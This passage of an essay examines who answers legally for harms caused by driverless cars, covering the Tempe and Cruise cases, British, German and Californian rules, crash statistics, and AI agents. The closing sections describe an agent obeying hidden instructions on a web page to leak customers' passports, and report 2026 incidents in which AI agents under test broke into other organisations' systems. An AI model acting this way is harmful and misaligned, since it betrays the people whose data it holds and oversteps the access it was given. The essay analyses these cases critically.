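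The prosecutor must then show that the programming caused the death. The usual first test is whether the death would have happened without the defendant's act, but on its own this test includes far too many people, some of whom nobody would call criminals. If a coder at the taxi company had improved the route planner, and the improvement sent the car down this street, the man would not have been hit without her work. Bo cites a similar example from German law, in which a driver speeds, slows down to the limit, and five minutes later hits a pedestrian who has slipped. The driver would have been somewhere else if he had never sped, but speeding laws don't exist to keep drivers away from particular places at particular times.

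Courts and scholars have therefore added narrower tests. Several depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, or whether it was the kind of harm that made the conduct risky. Under these tests, the engineer who chose 0.8 is easier to hold responsible than the coder who improved the route planner, because late braking for pedestrians is the risk that a higher threshold creates.

Time does not break the connection by itself, but later events can. Bo discusses several:

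- A pedestrian slips and falls into the road without warning. If nobody could have anticipated this, it breaks the link between the programmer and the death.
- Someone puts stickers on a road sign to fool the car. The programmer's position depends on whether she could have anticipated the attack and should have protected the car against it.
- An outside company labels the training data wrongly. Bo thinks the programmer arguably could not have foreseen the resulting crash.
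- The person in the driver's seat fails to take over because the display is confusing. Bo would generally put the design of displays outside a programmer's duties.

She is probably too generous about the labels. Anyone who orders a million labelled images knows that some labels will be wrong, and can check a sample. Somebody at the company also designed the confusing display, so that example only shifts the question of responsibility to another maker.

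Bo proposes holding programmers responsible for the risks that their job obliged them to prevent and that they could understand and anticipate. This helps with the problem of many hands, since a prosecutor could start with job descriptions. It works less well when preventing the risk was nobody's job, as with the two teams whose separate changes to the software made the taxi brake too late.

She also argues that programmers' control begins when they design the system and continues while people use it. That is true of an engineer who still works on the software, but it is hard to apply to one who left three years ago and can't change it, even though that engineer's choice still affects the car. A prosecutor may not need to prove continuing control, because someone can be guilty of a death that happens long after their careless act.

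A prosecution over the Tempe death would still have been hard. The software did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crossing, and the death of a woman crossing there was well within the risk this created. Vasquez's inattention came later, but it was foreseeable. However, the public record does not name anyone who chose to design the software this way, and any engineer charged could have replied that she relied on the operator to brake. It would have been very difficult to prove beyond reasonable doubt that one person among hundreds was grossly careless to rely on that.

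Courts have sent engineers to prison over car software, but for deception. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who helped develop software to cheat on American emissions tests, was sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2017. He knew its purpose, which made his guilt much easier to prove than carelessness in setting a threshold would be.

Bo warns against making too many programming mistakes into crimes, because the technology might save many lives. Another reason for caution is that an engineer who fears prison may stop writing down her doubts, and those notes are the evidence an injured person most needs. This supports charging only the worst cases, such as that of an engineer who hid test results about pedestrians.

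### Charging the company

Bo suggests that charging the company with a crime may suit software development better than charging individuals, because so many people contribute to the work, but notes that not every legal system allows this. German law, for example, punishes companies with administrative fines instead of criminal convictions.

English prosecutors met this difficulty after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987. They charged the company that ran it with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in 1990. At that time a company could be guilty only if one sufficiently senior person in it was personally guilty, and the failures were spread across too many people. That rule gave legal force to the sixth premise of the argument that no one answers.

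Parliament replaced the rule with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A jury can now convict an organisation if the way it managed its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, provided that senior management played a substantial part. Under a law like this, a prosecutor could have put Uber's staffing cut, its missing safety manager and its braking delay to a jury together, without identifying who was responsible for each. The offence covers only deaths, so it could not apply to the case of the woman dragged by the Cruise taxi.

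An American company can generally be convicted of a crime that an employee commits at work, at least partly to benefit the company. Prosecutors rarely bring such cases over defective cars. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three young women died in a Pinto. Such a prosecution was very unusual at the time.

### What happened to Cruise

The authorities punished Cruise in several ways after its taxi dragged a woman in October 2023:

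| When | Who acted | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California's motor vehicle department | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information |
| November 2023 | Cruise, under federal recall law | Updated the software in 950 cars | The car's response to a collision |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty | Incomplete information about the crash |
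| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and a consent order | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | A false report to NHTSA |

Under a consent order, which is an agreement that a regulator can enforce, Cruise had to accept at least two years of closer supervision and report on how it was correcting its failures. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company keeps its promises.

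The three penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told the authorities or left out, rather than for running over the woman or for the pull-over manoeuvre. No individual at Cruise appears to have faced charges, although the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other senior people.

Concealment is easier to punish than a bad design. An official can compare a report with the video and see that the report leaves out the dragging. The report also has a date and a sender. To punish the manoeuvre itself, the official would have to show that a careful developer would have programmed the car differently, and no federal rule set out how a driverless car should behave after a collision.

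The suspension is the exception, because the state based it partly on danger to the public. It probably hurt Cruise much more than the fines did, since the company could no longer carry passengers in San Francisco without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, although it gave the cost of expanding and the competition as its reasons.

### Permits and recalls

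A regulator that controls a permit can make a company change its software without knowing who wrote it. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, California's DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The crash that injured the woman happened about six weeks later.

The department can now order such a cut under its 2026 rules, which let it reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in each car. It lifts the restriction once the company has shown how it dealt with the problem. It can still suspend a permit immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information, and it can suspend cars whose driving system is under an open recall. The company can have a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but the suspension stays in force while it waits. Smaller penalties make a regulator more likely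 to act early, because shutting down a whole service over a few bad turns would seem excessive.

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, so NHTSA has no permit to withdraw. If it later finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, it can order a recall, though manufacturers usually start one themselves once an investigation is under way. The company must then tell owners and fix the fault for free.

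Recalls do change software, but often late. In December 2023, more than four years after the crash in Key Largo, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the new checks were good enough. Waymo's school bus recall led to a similar inquiry. Recalls are also poorly suited to problems that stem partly from how a company trains and supervises its remote assistants.

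NHTSA's existing standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none measures how well software drives. In 2025 the agency announced plans to revise older rules that assume a human driver, including rules on windscreen wipers, and in 2026 it has been working on what would be the first federal performance standards for driving systems. Such a standard might specify how soon a car must brake for a dummy that comes out from between parked vans at a given distance. The taxi company would then have to show that 0.8 passed the test before selling a ride. Until a standard like that is in force, NHTSA has to argue about each defect after the cars are on the road.

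### Britain's answer: a company that must answer for the driving

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company takes general responsibility for how the car drives. This company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, might be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be reputable and have enough money to meet its obligations. The safety principles for authorised cars must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers".

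If an authorised car breaks traffic rules or drives dangerously, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. In the taxi case, nobody would need to decide whether the engineer, the coder or the manager was "the driver".

While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge in the Act, commits no offence because of how the car drives. She still has to keep the car insured and take over when the system properly signals for it. If a car needs nobody in that seat, a separate licensed operator has to oversee each journey.

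The immunity depends on the authorisation, so it would not have protected Vasquez, who was supervising a test car, or George McGee, whose Tesla only assisted him. People who must supervise imperfect software can therefore still be prosecuted, and they are the most likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The Act also creates duties of candour, which are duties to be open with the authorities. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives safety information that is false or misleading. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured because of a danger the company failed to disclose. Senior managers who agreed to the offence, or knowingly let it happen, can also be guilty.

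If Cruise had operated under these rules, its managers might have faced personal charges over the company's failure to report the dragging. These sections would not have made them liable merely because the pull-over manoeuvre was a bad idea. Britain's new offences therefore also mostly target concealment, although the general law on manslaughter still applies.

Inspectors appointed under the Act will investigate crashes to learn from them, without assigning blame. That may encourage engineers to speak openly, as it does in aviation. An injured person who wants somebody punished will have to go to the police instead.

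Most of this is not yet in operation. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government aims to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it said that small pilots of taxi and bus-like services with no safety driver would start in spring 2026, earlier than planned. The Uber and Wayve taxis in London still have a safety driver.

### Germany's technical supervisor

German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that a technical supervisor, an individual person, is available while it runs. The supervisor does not watch the road constantly. When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also switch the car off if its signals show that it should no longer be driving.

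This gives an injured person a particular human whose actions they can ask about, which the British system doesn't guarantee. But the supervisor knows little about why the software behaves as it does, and is responsible for only a few of the many decisions involved. A prosecutor could easily treat the supervisor as the driver, with much the same result as in Tempe.

One German rule reduces that danger by requiring that the car be able to check any manoeuvre its supervisor orders, and that it refuse the manoeuvre and stay in a safe state if people would be put at risk. In Austin, the software of a stopped taxi was unsure about a school bus and asked a remote assistant for help. The assistant's wrong "No" was enough to send the taxi past the bus. Under the German rule, a developer would have needed to add a further check before the car moved off. That check might also have failed, since the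 software was already unsure about the bus, but the developer would at least have had to plan for a supervisor's mistake.

### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Punishment comes only after someone has been harmed, so regulators increasingly ask companies to explain their decisions in advance. The main tool is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. California now requires a "comprehensive description" of one before a company can offer driverless rides. It must cover hardware and software failures, the limits of the design, the risks of machine learning, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations.

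A safety case might well have made a difference in Tempe. Uber would have had to claim, with evidence, that its car could handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It already trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, so a reviewer would have had good reason to ask how the software handled them. If Uber had answered that the operator would brake, its argument would have depended on the operator paying attention, and Uber would have had to revise it when cutting the crew from two people to one.

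The company writes the safety case for its own product, which is a weakness. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the plane's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. A developer whose cars have driven millions of miles without incident could make the same mistake.

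California's reviewers will also see less than the full argument. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the California DMV accepts that no single safety standard exists for driving systems and asks companies to describe the standards and methods they used. Companies need to explain how their evidence supports the case but do not have to submit all of it, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous". That is sensible for a small team of officials, who can call in outside experts, but a reviewer might never see the test results behind the 0.8.

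Updates are a bigger problem because an ordinary software release doesn't require an amended permit. A company must apply for one, with an updated safety case, before it adds a new area or type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or makes certain other listed changes. The taxi company could move its threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 without asking anyone. A release like the one behind Waymo's school bus recall wouldn't need new approval either, unless it also made one of the listed changes.

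Recorded data help after a crash, but the company has to install the recorder beforehand. California requires the car to record at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision and the company to keep the data for three years. A rule like this could have spared the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case a long argument. Tesla said at first that it did not have key data from the car, but the plaintiffs' expert later recovered them from the car's computer.

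But California's rule doesn't cover Autopilot, because it applies only to Level 3 and above. The minimum recording it requires would also have missed the worst part of the San Francisco crash, the dragging, because it covers only the time before the first impact. The department could still ask for whatever video the company had. Even a perfect recording, like H1ghlander's logs, would show what the vehicle did but not why.

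The reasons for a decision are more likely to be preserved if a named person has to sign for it. If one manager at Waymo had needed to give written approval for a car to move on a remote assistant's answer alone, investigators in the Austin case would know whom to ask, and the manager might have wanted a second check before signing.

California has a modest version of this. The party that completes each plan or report in a permit application must sign it under penalty of perjury. Signers risk prosecution for perjury if they knowingly submit a false report, but not if they honestly approve a poor design. The signer may also be a compliance officer who had no say in the design.

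A named signatory could easily become a scapegoat too. If she has two days to review a release that forty engineers worked on, and her bosses expect her to approve it, her signature is weak evidence of who made the decision. She needs time to examine the evidence and the authority to delay the release, but California's signature rule doesn't require that she have either.

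## Does the gap grow as driverless fleets and other AI systems spread?

One manager might be able to answer for one release of a taxi's software. It is harder to see who could answer when a company runs a hundred thousand taxis, or when similar software books flights and writes code for millions of people. The argument that accountability gaps will grow as these systems spread has four steps:

1. A developer copies each design decision to every vehicle, so one mistake can hurt people in many cities.
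2. Developers rely more on learned driving models, which leaves fewer rules that a person chose and could explain.
3. More companies contribute to each car, which makes it harder to find the one whose decision mattered.
4. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, act for many users at once and take the same problems beyond the road.

All four are partly true. But if driverless cars cause much less harm than human drivers, the number of harms that nobody answers for could fall even as their share of all harms rises.

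### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo, the only American robotaxi company that publishes detailed mileage, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, even though the count includes crashes that other drivers caused. At that rate, Waymo's cars were still in roughly 180 crashes in which somebody reported an injury.

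In a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that driverless Waymos were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Their preprint, *Rise of the machines*, covers about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. The Waymos were in 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 75%.

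Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people report only about half of their crashes to the police. To allow for this, the three researchers read the reports on 736 crashes from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. These were judgement calls, but the researchers also counted the doubtful cases, which makes Waymo look worse.

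The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. The results also depend on the human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo estimates a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS used. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS researchers used police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo does much better than human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of its lead is less certain than a figure like 82% suggests.

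Deaths are too rare for a good comparison. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a 2016 paper's calculation that proving a driverless car's safety could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. About 39,000 Americans die on the roads each year, over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, the distance Waymo has covered would produce about three deaths, so an actual count of one or five would mean little.

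Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash. An opinion piece in Streetsblog mentions blocked bike lanes and a July 2026 warning from federal regulators about a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. If a stopped taxi delays an ambulance by two minutes, the patient may never learn that someone could be asked to explain the delay.

### Fewer crashes, more of them without a driver

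Suppose human driving in some city causes 100 crashes a year, and driverless cars would crash 68% less often over the same miles. As they take over more of the driving, the numbers change like this:

| Share of driving taken over | Crashes with a human driver | Crashes without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A quarter | 75 | 8 | 83 |
| Half | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| All | 0 | 32 | 32 |

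Total harm falls at every stage, while crashes without a driver rise from 0 to 32. Someone may still answer for a crash without a driver, so the rise alone doesn't show that accountability is collapsing.

Some crashes by human drivers also go unanswered for, because the driver flees and the police never find them. Suppose nobody answers for 10 of the original 100 crashes and 8 of the 32 driverless ones. The number of unanswered crashes has fallen, but their share has risen from 10% to 25%. The number would grow only if nobody answered for more than 10 of the 32, about three times the rate for human drivers. That could happen if companies routinely settled in secret and regulators never saw the records.

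We can't really tell from the 68% figure what would happen if driverless cars replaced all human driving. Teoh and colleagues did not judge the Waymo to be the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes they counted. Some of the other drivers had run into the back of the Waymo, and they can answer for that in the usual way. If every car were driverless, those drivers would be gone, and the total might fall well below 32. On the other hand, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody on board. Empty cars mean fewer people to injure, but they also add traffic, which would cancel some of the benefit. Other companies' cars may also crash more often than Waymo's.

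Schneier describes two opposing views of figures like these. A neurosurgeon calls driverless cars a public health breakthrough and compares them to a drug that works so well in a trial that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. A critic of the industry replies that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths and investigated each one. The neurosurgeon has the better argument about whether to allow the cars, because a drug trial is judged by whether patients on the drug do better than those on the placebo. But the critic is right that a good average doesn't excuse a company from explaining individual deaths. A drug company has to investigate serious harm to patients in a trial even if the drug saves lives overall.

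In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries because of its cars. That number is the difference between an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had and how many happened, so nobody can identify the 841 people. Someone injured by a Waymo might have been safe if a person had been driving. Telling him about the 841 would be little comfort and wouldn't explain why the car hit him.

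### One decision in every car

A human driver who brakes too late endangers the people near one car, but if a taxi company sets its threshold at 0.8, every taxi it owns brakes late in the same situation. Faults may be no more frequent on average than before, but they happen all at once.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each has a 1% chance of a particular dangerous fault. On average, 10 cars will have it. If the faults are independent, as when a mechanic occasionally fits a brake pipe badly, the actual number will usually be close to 10. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically is from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.

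If the fault is in software that all 1,000 cars share, there is a 1% chance that every car has it and a 99% chance that none does. The expected number of faulty cars is still 10, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.

Real fleets lie in between, because cars with the same software still have different tyres, sensors and wear. If *r* is the correlation between any two cars' faults, the standard deviation is √(9.9 × (1 + 999*r*)). With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 32, ten times as large as with independent faults.

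A company whose cars all share a fault can therefore have an excellent record until the fault causes crashes. It may then face more claims at once than it can pay, and a small developer could go bankrupt just when victims need compensation. Insurance can help, but insurers also prefer risks that don't produce many claims at the same time.

The objection to this first step is that the company has copied a decision without making any new ones. If the choice of 0.8 leads to forty injuries in different cities, there is still only one decision to explain. The man with the broken hip could not afford the experts he needed, but forty people with the same claim could split the $200,000 bill at $5,000 each. Copying a mistake increases the harm, but it also makes it cheaper for each victim to find out who was responsible, provided the victims learn about one another. If the company settles the first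 claim confidentially, the other thirty-nine victims have to start again.

### Who bears the risk of a shared choice?

The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu argues that shared software can cause harm that can't be seen in any single crash. Human drivers react to emergencies in different ways, but cars with the same software react alike, so even a small preference in the software can repeatedly shift risk onto the same group.

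Liu borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a driverless car can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists. If its makers programmed it to minimise injury, it hits the one wearing a helmet, because she is more likely to survive. That might be defensible in a single crash, but as a policy for every car, it puts the extra risk on people who took precautions.

Liu then imagines an "immunity device" that makes driverless cars steer away from whoever carries it. A society might first give it to a few people with rare skills. But if companies could sell it, people who couldn't afford one would bear the risk that buyers had paid to avoid. Liu acknowledges that this is speculation, and no carmaker appears to be planning anything like it.

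Liu's more practical worry is that courts look at crashes one at a time. The company can defend each decision separately, and perhaps nobody there meant to disadvantage any group. The law may not recognise a slightly higher risk as an injury. He sees this as a second responsibility gap, in addition to the usual one about who is to blame for a particular crash.

Liu's argument applies even though cars rarely have to choose between two motorcyclists, because a threshold or a poor set of training recordings can shift risk without anyone thinking about who will bear it. Suppose a fleet hits thirty pedestrians in a year, and six of them use wheelchairs, although wheelchair users make up only 1% of the people on those streets. Each crash might look like bad luck on a dark road, but together the six suggest that the cars recognise wheelchair users too late.

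Human drivers also share bad habits, such as failing to check for cyclists before opening a door, and nobody can correct those with a software update. A fleet's owner can find a pattern in its cars' mistakes and fix it. But finding the pattern requires counting crashes for each group of road users, and the public figures don't allow that for every group. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found only three Waymo crashes with cyclists. That was 19% above the human rate, but with so few crashes the true rate could have been less than half the human one or more than three times as high. Over many more miles, Waymo reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where it would have expected 65 with human drivers, which is reassuring about cyclists in general. The police records that Teoh and colleagues used don't identify people on electric scooters and similar devices, so they could make no comparison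 for that group, and neither source has a figure for wheelchair users.

Liu suggests that people who profit from driverless cars, or ride in them, should have to justify the risks they impose on everyone else. He would also ask why a harm happened before asking who did it. For the developer, this could mean publishing crash rates for each group it can identify and explaining any that are higher than the rate for human drivers. Blaming individual riders would be less useful, because they have no way of knowing that their taxi is worse at recognising wheelchairs.

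### When nobody wrote the rule

Some developers now train a single model to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. A taxi built this way might still brake half a second late for a man stepping out from between vans, but an investigator would find no 0.8 threshold in it. Matthias's worry about machines that their makers can't predict seems more serious here than it did for a taxi that used the threshold.

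The makers can still test a model whose workings they can't read. They could simulate 10,000 people stepping out from between vans and count how often it brakes late. If it does so 300 times and a manager approves the release anyway, she can tell the injured man what she knew and why she accepted it. Her explanation would be about as good as the engineer's reason for choosing 0.8. It may be better than a human driver's, since people also know little about how their own brains work and often make up their reasons afterwards.

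However, this works only for situations that somebody thought to test. If nobody tried the model on wheelchair users at night, there is no figure to explain, though a manager can still answer for the failure to test. The harder cases are combinations that few people would have thought of, such as a wheelchair with a reflective blanket in front of a mirrored shopfront.

Repairs are also less predictable when they require retraining a whole model. Retraining it to brake earlier for wheelchair users may make it behave oddly at roundabouts. An engineer who lowers a threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 knows roughly what will happen, though she should still check for false alarms. After retraining, the company would need to repeat most of its tests before each release, and the pressure to skip some grows with the number of releases.

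The people who build a learned model still make decisions about how the car behaves, but they do so by choosing the data, tests and acceptable failure rates. Whether they can be held accountable depends heavily on whether the company writes those decisions down. A hand-written rule is at least a partial record in code, while a learned model leaves an outsider much less to read if the notes are missing.

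### More companies behind each car

A driverless taxi may have one company's cameras, another's maps and a third's chassis, while contractors label its training images and staff its remote assistance desk. The problem of many hands then extends across several companies with separate legal teams.

In a small example from the federal crash reports, having more companies involved led to more reports rather than none, because the rules required each company to report. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports but found only 977 separate incidents, because companies had sent updates and sometimes two companies had reported the same crash. General Motors filed alongside Cruise, and the contractor Transdev, which handled Waymo's test drivers, filed alongside Waymo.

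No such rule covers everyone further up the supply chain. Leibo and colleagues point out that an AI system may use open-source code written by volunteers around the world, which makes it hard to trace a harm to any one of them. But the injured man doesn't need to find the volunteer if the law makes the developer answer for the whole car, as Britain's 2024 Act would. The developer chose to use the code and could have tested it. The suppliers then matter mainly when the companies divide the bill. This arrangement fails if the developer has gone out of business or has no record of which version of the code the car was running.

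A long supply chain can also weaken the checks. A developer may hire a separate company to test its software and trust the result because the tester is independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that two organisations with different owners, managers and budgets can still make the same mistakes if they build on the same AI model or the same data. The paper is about software security, where similar AI models may write a program, defend it and test it.

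Let *b* be the chance that the builder's software makes an error in a given situation, and *t* the chance that the tester misses it. The average chance that an error gets past both is:

P = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

E stands for the average over all situations. The last term, the covariance, is positive when the builder and the tester tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose each fails in 10% of situations. If their failures are unrelated, the covariance is zero and an error gets through in 1% of situations. If they always fail in the same situations, the covariance is 0.09 and an error gets through in 10%, so the test catches nothing, although both companies could truthfully describe it as independent.

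Human programmers also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In an experiment that Ghanem cites, 27 independently written versions of the same program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. He treats the idea that AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together as an untested hypothesis, and applying it to cars is a further step. Still, a developer can check for the problem by planting known errors and comparing how many of them the tester catches with how many of the developer's own errors it catches. A regulator could reasonably ask for that comparison before giving much weight to an outside test.

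### When the gap shrinks

In some ways, answering for a crash is easier with a driverless fleet than with human drivers. A driverless taxi has an identifiable company responsible for it and cameras that recorded what happened, whereas a human driver may flee, lie or misremember. The company can also correct all its other taxis at once, while a driver who learns from a crash improves only her own driving. These advantages are large, but each depends on certain conditions.

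The responsible party is easiest to identify when one company builds the software, owns the cars and runs the service. It is harder to identify for a ten-year-old private car whose owner has skipped updates and whose software developer has shut down. The gap might therefore shrink as driverless taxis spread but grow as privately owned driverless cars do, even if both use equally good software.

Full logs help only if somebody outside the company can see them. Teoh and colleagues report that nearly all crash descriptions in the federal database had parts blacked out, and that companies had withheld some entirely. No national rule requires companies to report their mileage, so nobody outside Cruise or Zoox could calculate a crash rate for them. The researchers had to remove duplicate reports and read the descriptions themselves, a method they call unsustainable as incidents increase.

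David Harkey, the institute's president, likewise says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". This may be the best evidence that the gap could grow. The companies would know more about their crashes than any human driver ever did, but outsiders could check a shrinking share of that information.

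That problem is easier to fix than a learned model's opacity. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles every month by location, and whether a person was supervising. They also want reports to distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, because the federal database puts both under one heading. In 2025 the regulator raised the damage threshold for reports, which should at least reduce trivial ones.

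A software update sent to every car is valuable when the fault is in the software and the company has understood it. It helps less when part of the problem lies elsewhere, as with the remote assistant's mistake in Austin. An update can also introduce a new fault into every car overnight. A cautious company might send each update to fifty cars first, but it would then take longer to fix a known danger in the rest.

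### Agents that act for many users

An AI agent might book a trip, pay a bill or change a company's software without asking a person to approve each step. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares such an agent to a human one, such as an estate agent who lets a flat for its owner. But an AI agent has instructions from its developer before the user gives it any, and it may pick up others from a web page or another agent.

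A small travel firm might handle bookings with an AI agent that a software company built on a model licensed from a large AI developer. The agent could open a hotel's web page, follow instructions that a criminal has hidden there, and send forty customers' passport details to a stranger. The criminal is most to blame but is the least likely of those involved to be found. The travel firm can't inspect the model. The software company let the agent read passports and send emails, but it had never heard of this hotel. The AI developer serves millions of users and knows nothing about these customers.

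A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses little more than the destination, but the user of an AI agent may choose its goal, its budget, which accounts it can open and how much of its work to check. The user can therefore bear more of the responsibility. This makes responsibility harder to assign, because the answer may differ for each of a million users of the same software.

Krook thinks that perhaps neither the developer nor the user is responsible when an agent commits a crime, because neither can predict what it will do. This conclusion is a little hasty, for the same reason Matthias's was. The software company may not foresee this hotel page, but it can easily foresee that some page will contain hidden instructions, because such attacks are well known. It could have made the agent ask a person before sending anyone's passport.

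Krook is more convincing about agents that hire people. One website already lets agents advertise physical jobs, and he found a listing that asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at a door in Barcelona. Someone could accept an equally harmless-looking job, such as carrying a parcel across town for $30, without knowing that they were helping with a theft an agent had planned.

To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers when a risk is common knowledge. He would also punish people who deliberately bypass an agent's safeguards, and hold developers strictly liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. The rule for developers makes sense because they can spread the cost and change the product. The rule for workers is much harder to defend. The worker carrying the parcel knows least about the plan and earns least from it but is the easiest to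 catch, so she is likely to become a moral crumple zone.

### California's rule against blaming the machine

A California law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers civil claims, so it applies to the invented taxi as well as to the travel firm's agent.

AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't decide who was at fault. The taxi company could not tell a court that its learned model had decided by itself to wait half a second. It could still argue that its testing was careful, that the injury was unforeseeable, or that the man stepped out recklessly. The travel firm, the software company and the AI developer could still blame one another, though not the agent. The forty customers would have to work out which of the three made the decision that mattered, unless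 a contract or another law settled it.

Few companies would have relied on that excuse alone, because courts already tend to treat software as a product or a tool. The law may matter more in negotiations, where a victim without a lawyer might have believed the excuse. It doesn't require anyone to keep logs or explain a design decision, so it changes accountability less than it changes arguments in court.

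### Who answered for the agents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. OpenAI's full account appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, along with reports from two outside research groups.

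Anthropic, another AI developer, announced on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. The tests went back to April, so the public may have learned of some of these incidents more than three months after they happened.

Both companies accepted that the agents were theirs, and neither blamed the software. They answered mainly by publishing reports. Official inquiries became public in September, when a US senator opened one into OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. These cases were relatively easy because the developer was running the agents itself, with no outside customer to share the responsibility. Even so, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. A taxi company would be in serious trouble if it took a week to discover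 that its car had hit someone.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Part of the reason is that a taxi company usually needs a permit to operate, and the state can suspend it if the cars are dangerous, as California did with Cruise. A company can generally release an agent without such a permit, so an official who thinks the agent is dangerous has to find some other legal power to stop it. A car approved for Phoenix also stays in Phoenix, while an agent can reach any system, in any country, that its tools and passwords will open.

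Motor insurance is compulsory in most places because legislators accepted that drivers would injure people who had no contract with them. AI agents can also harm strangers, but their users rarely have to insure against it. If the software company in the travel example had few assets, the customers might win their case but collect nothing.

A car also has a number plate. Leibo and colleagues argue that an AI agent needs something like a fixed address before anyone can hold it to account, so that people can identify it and direct a claim at it. They suggest registering agents with a trusted authority or giving them a cryptographic identity. This would help the forty customers find out which agent sent their passports and who was running it. It would help less with an agent that someone runs on a private computer from a freely downloadable model, because nobody can enforce registration of every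 copy or recall the copies that already exist.

AI agents also have no obvious equivalent of the mile. IIHS could compare Waymo with human drivers because both cover measurable distances and police have recorded crashes for decades. An agent might make ten thousand harmless bookings and one disastrous one in which it sends a customer's passport to a criminal, but nobody has good figures on how often human travel clerks do the same. Without that comparison, neither a company nor its critics can show whether its agents are safer than people.

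The man with the broken hip knows that something hit him, where it happened and which company's name was on the door. One of the travel firm's customers may find out a year later that someone has borrowed money in her name. She has no reason to connect the loan with a hotel booking, and by then the software company may have deleted the agent's logs.
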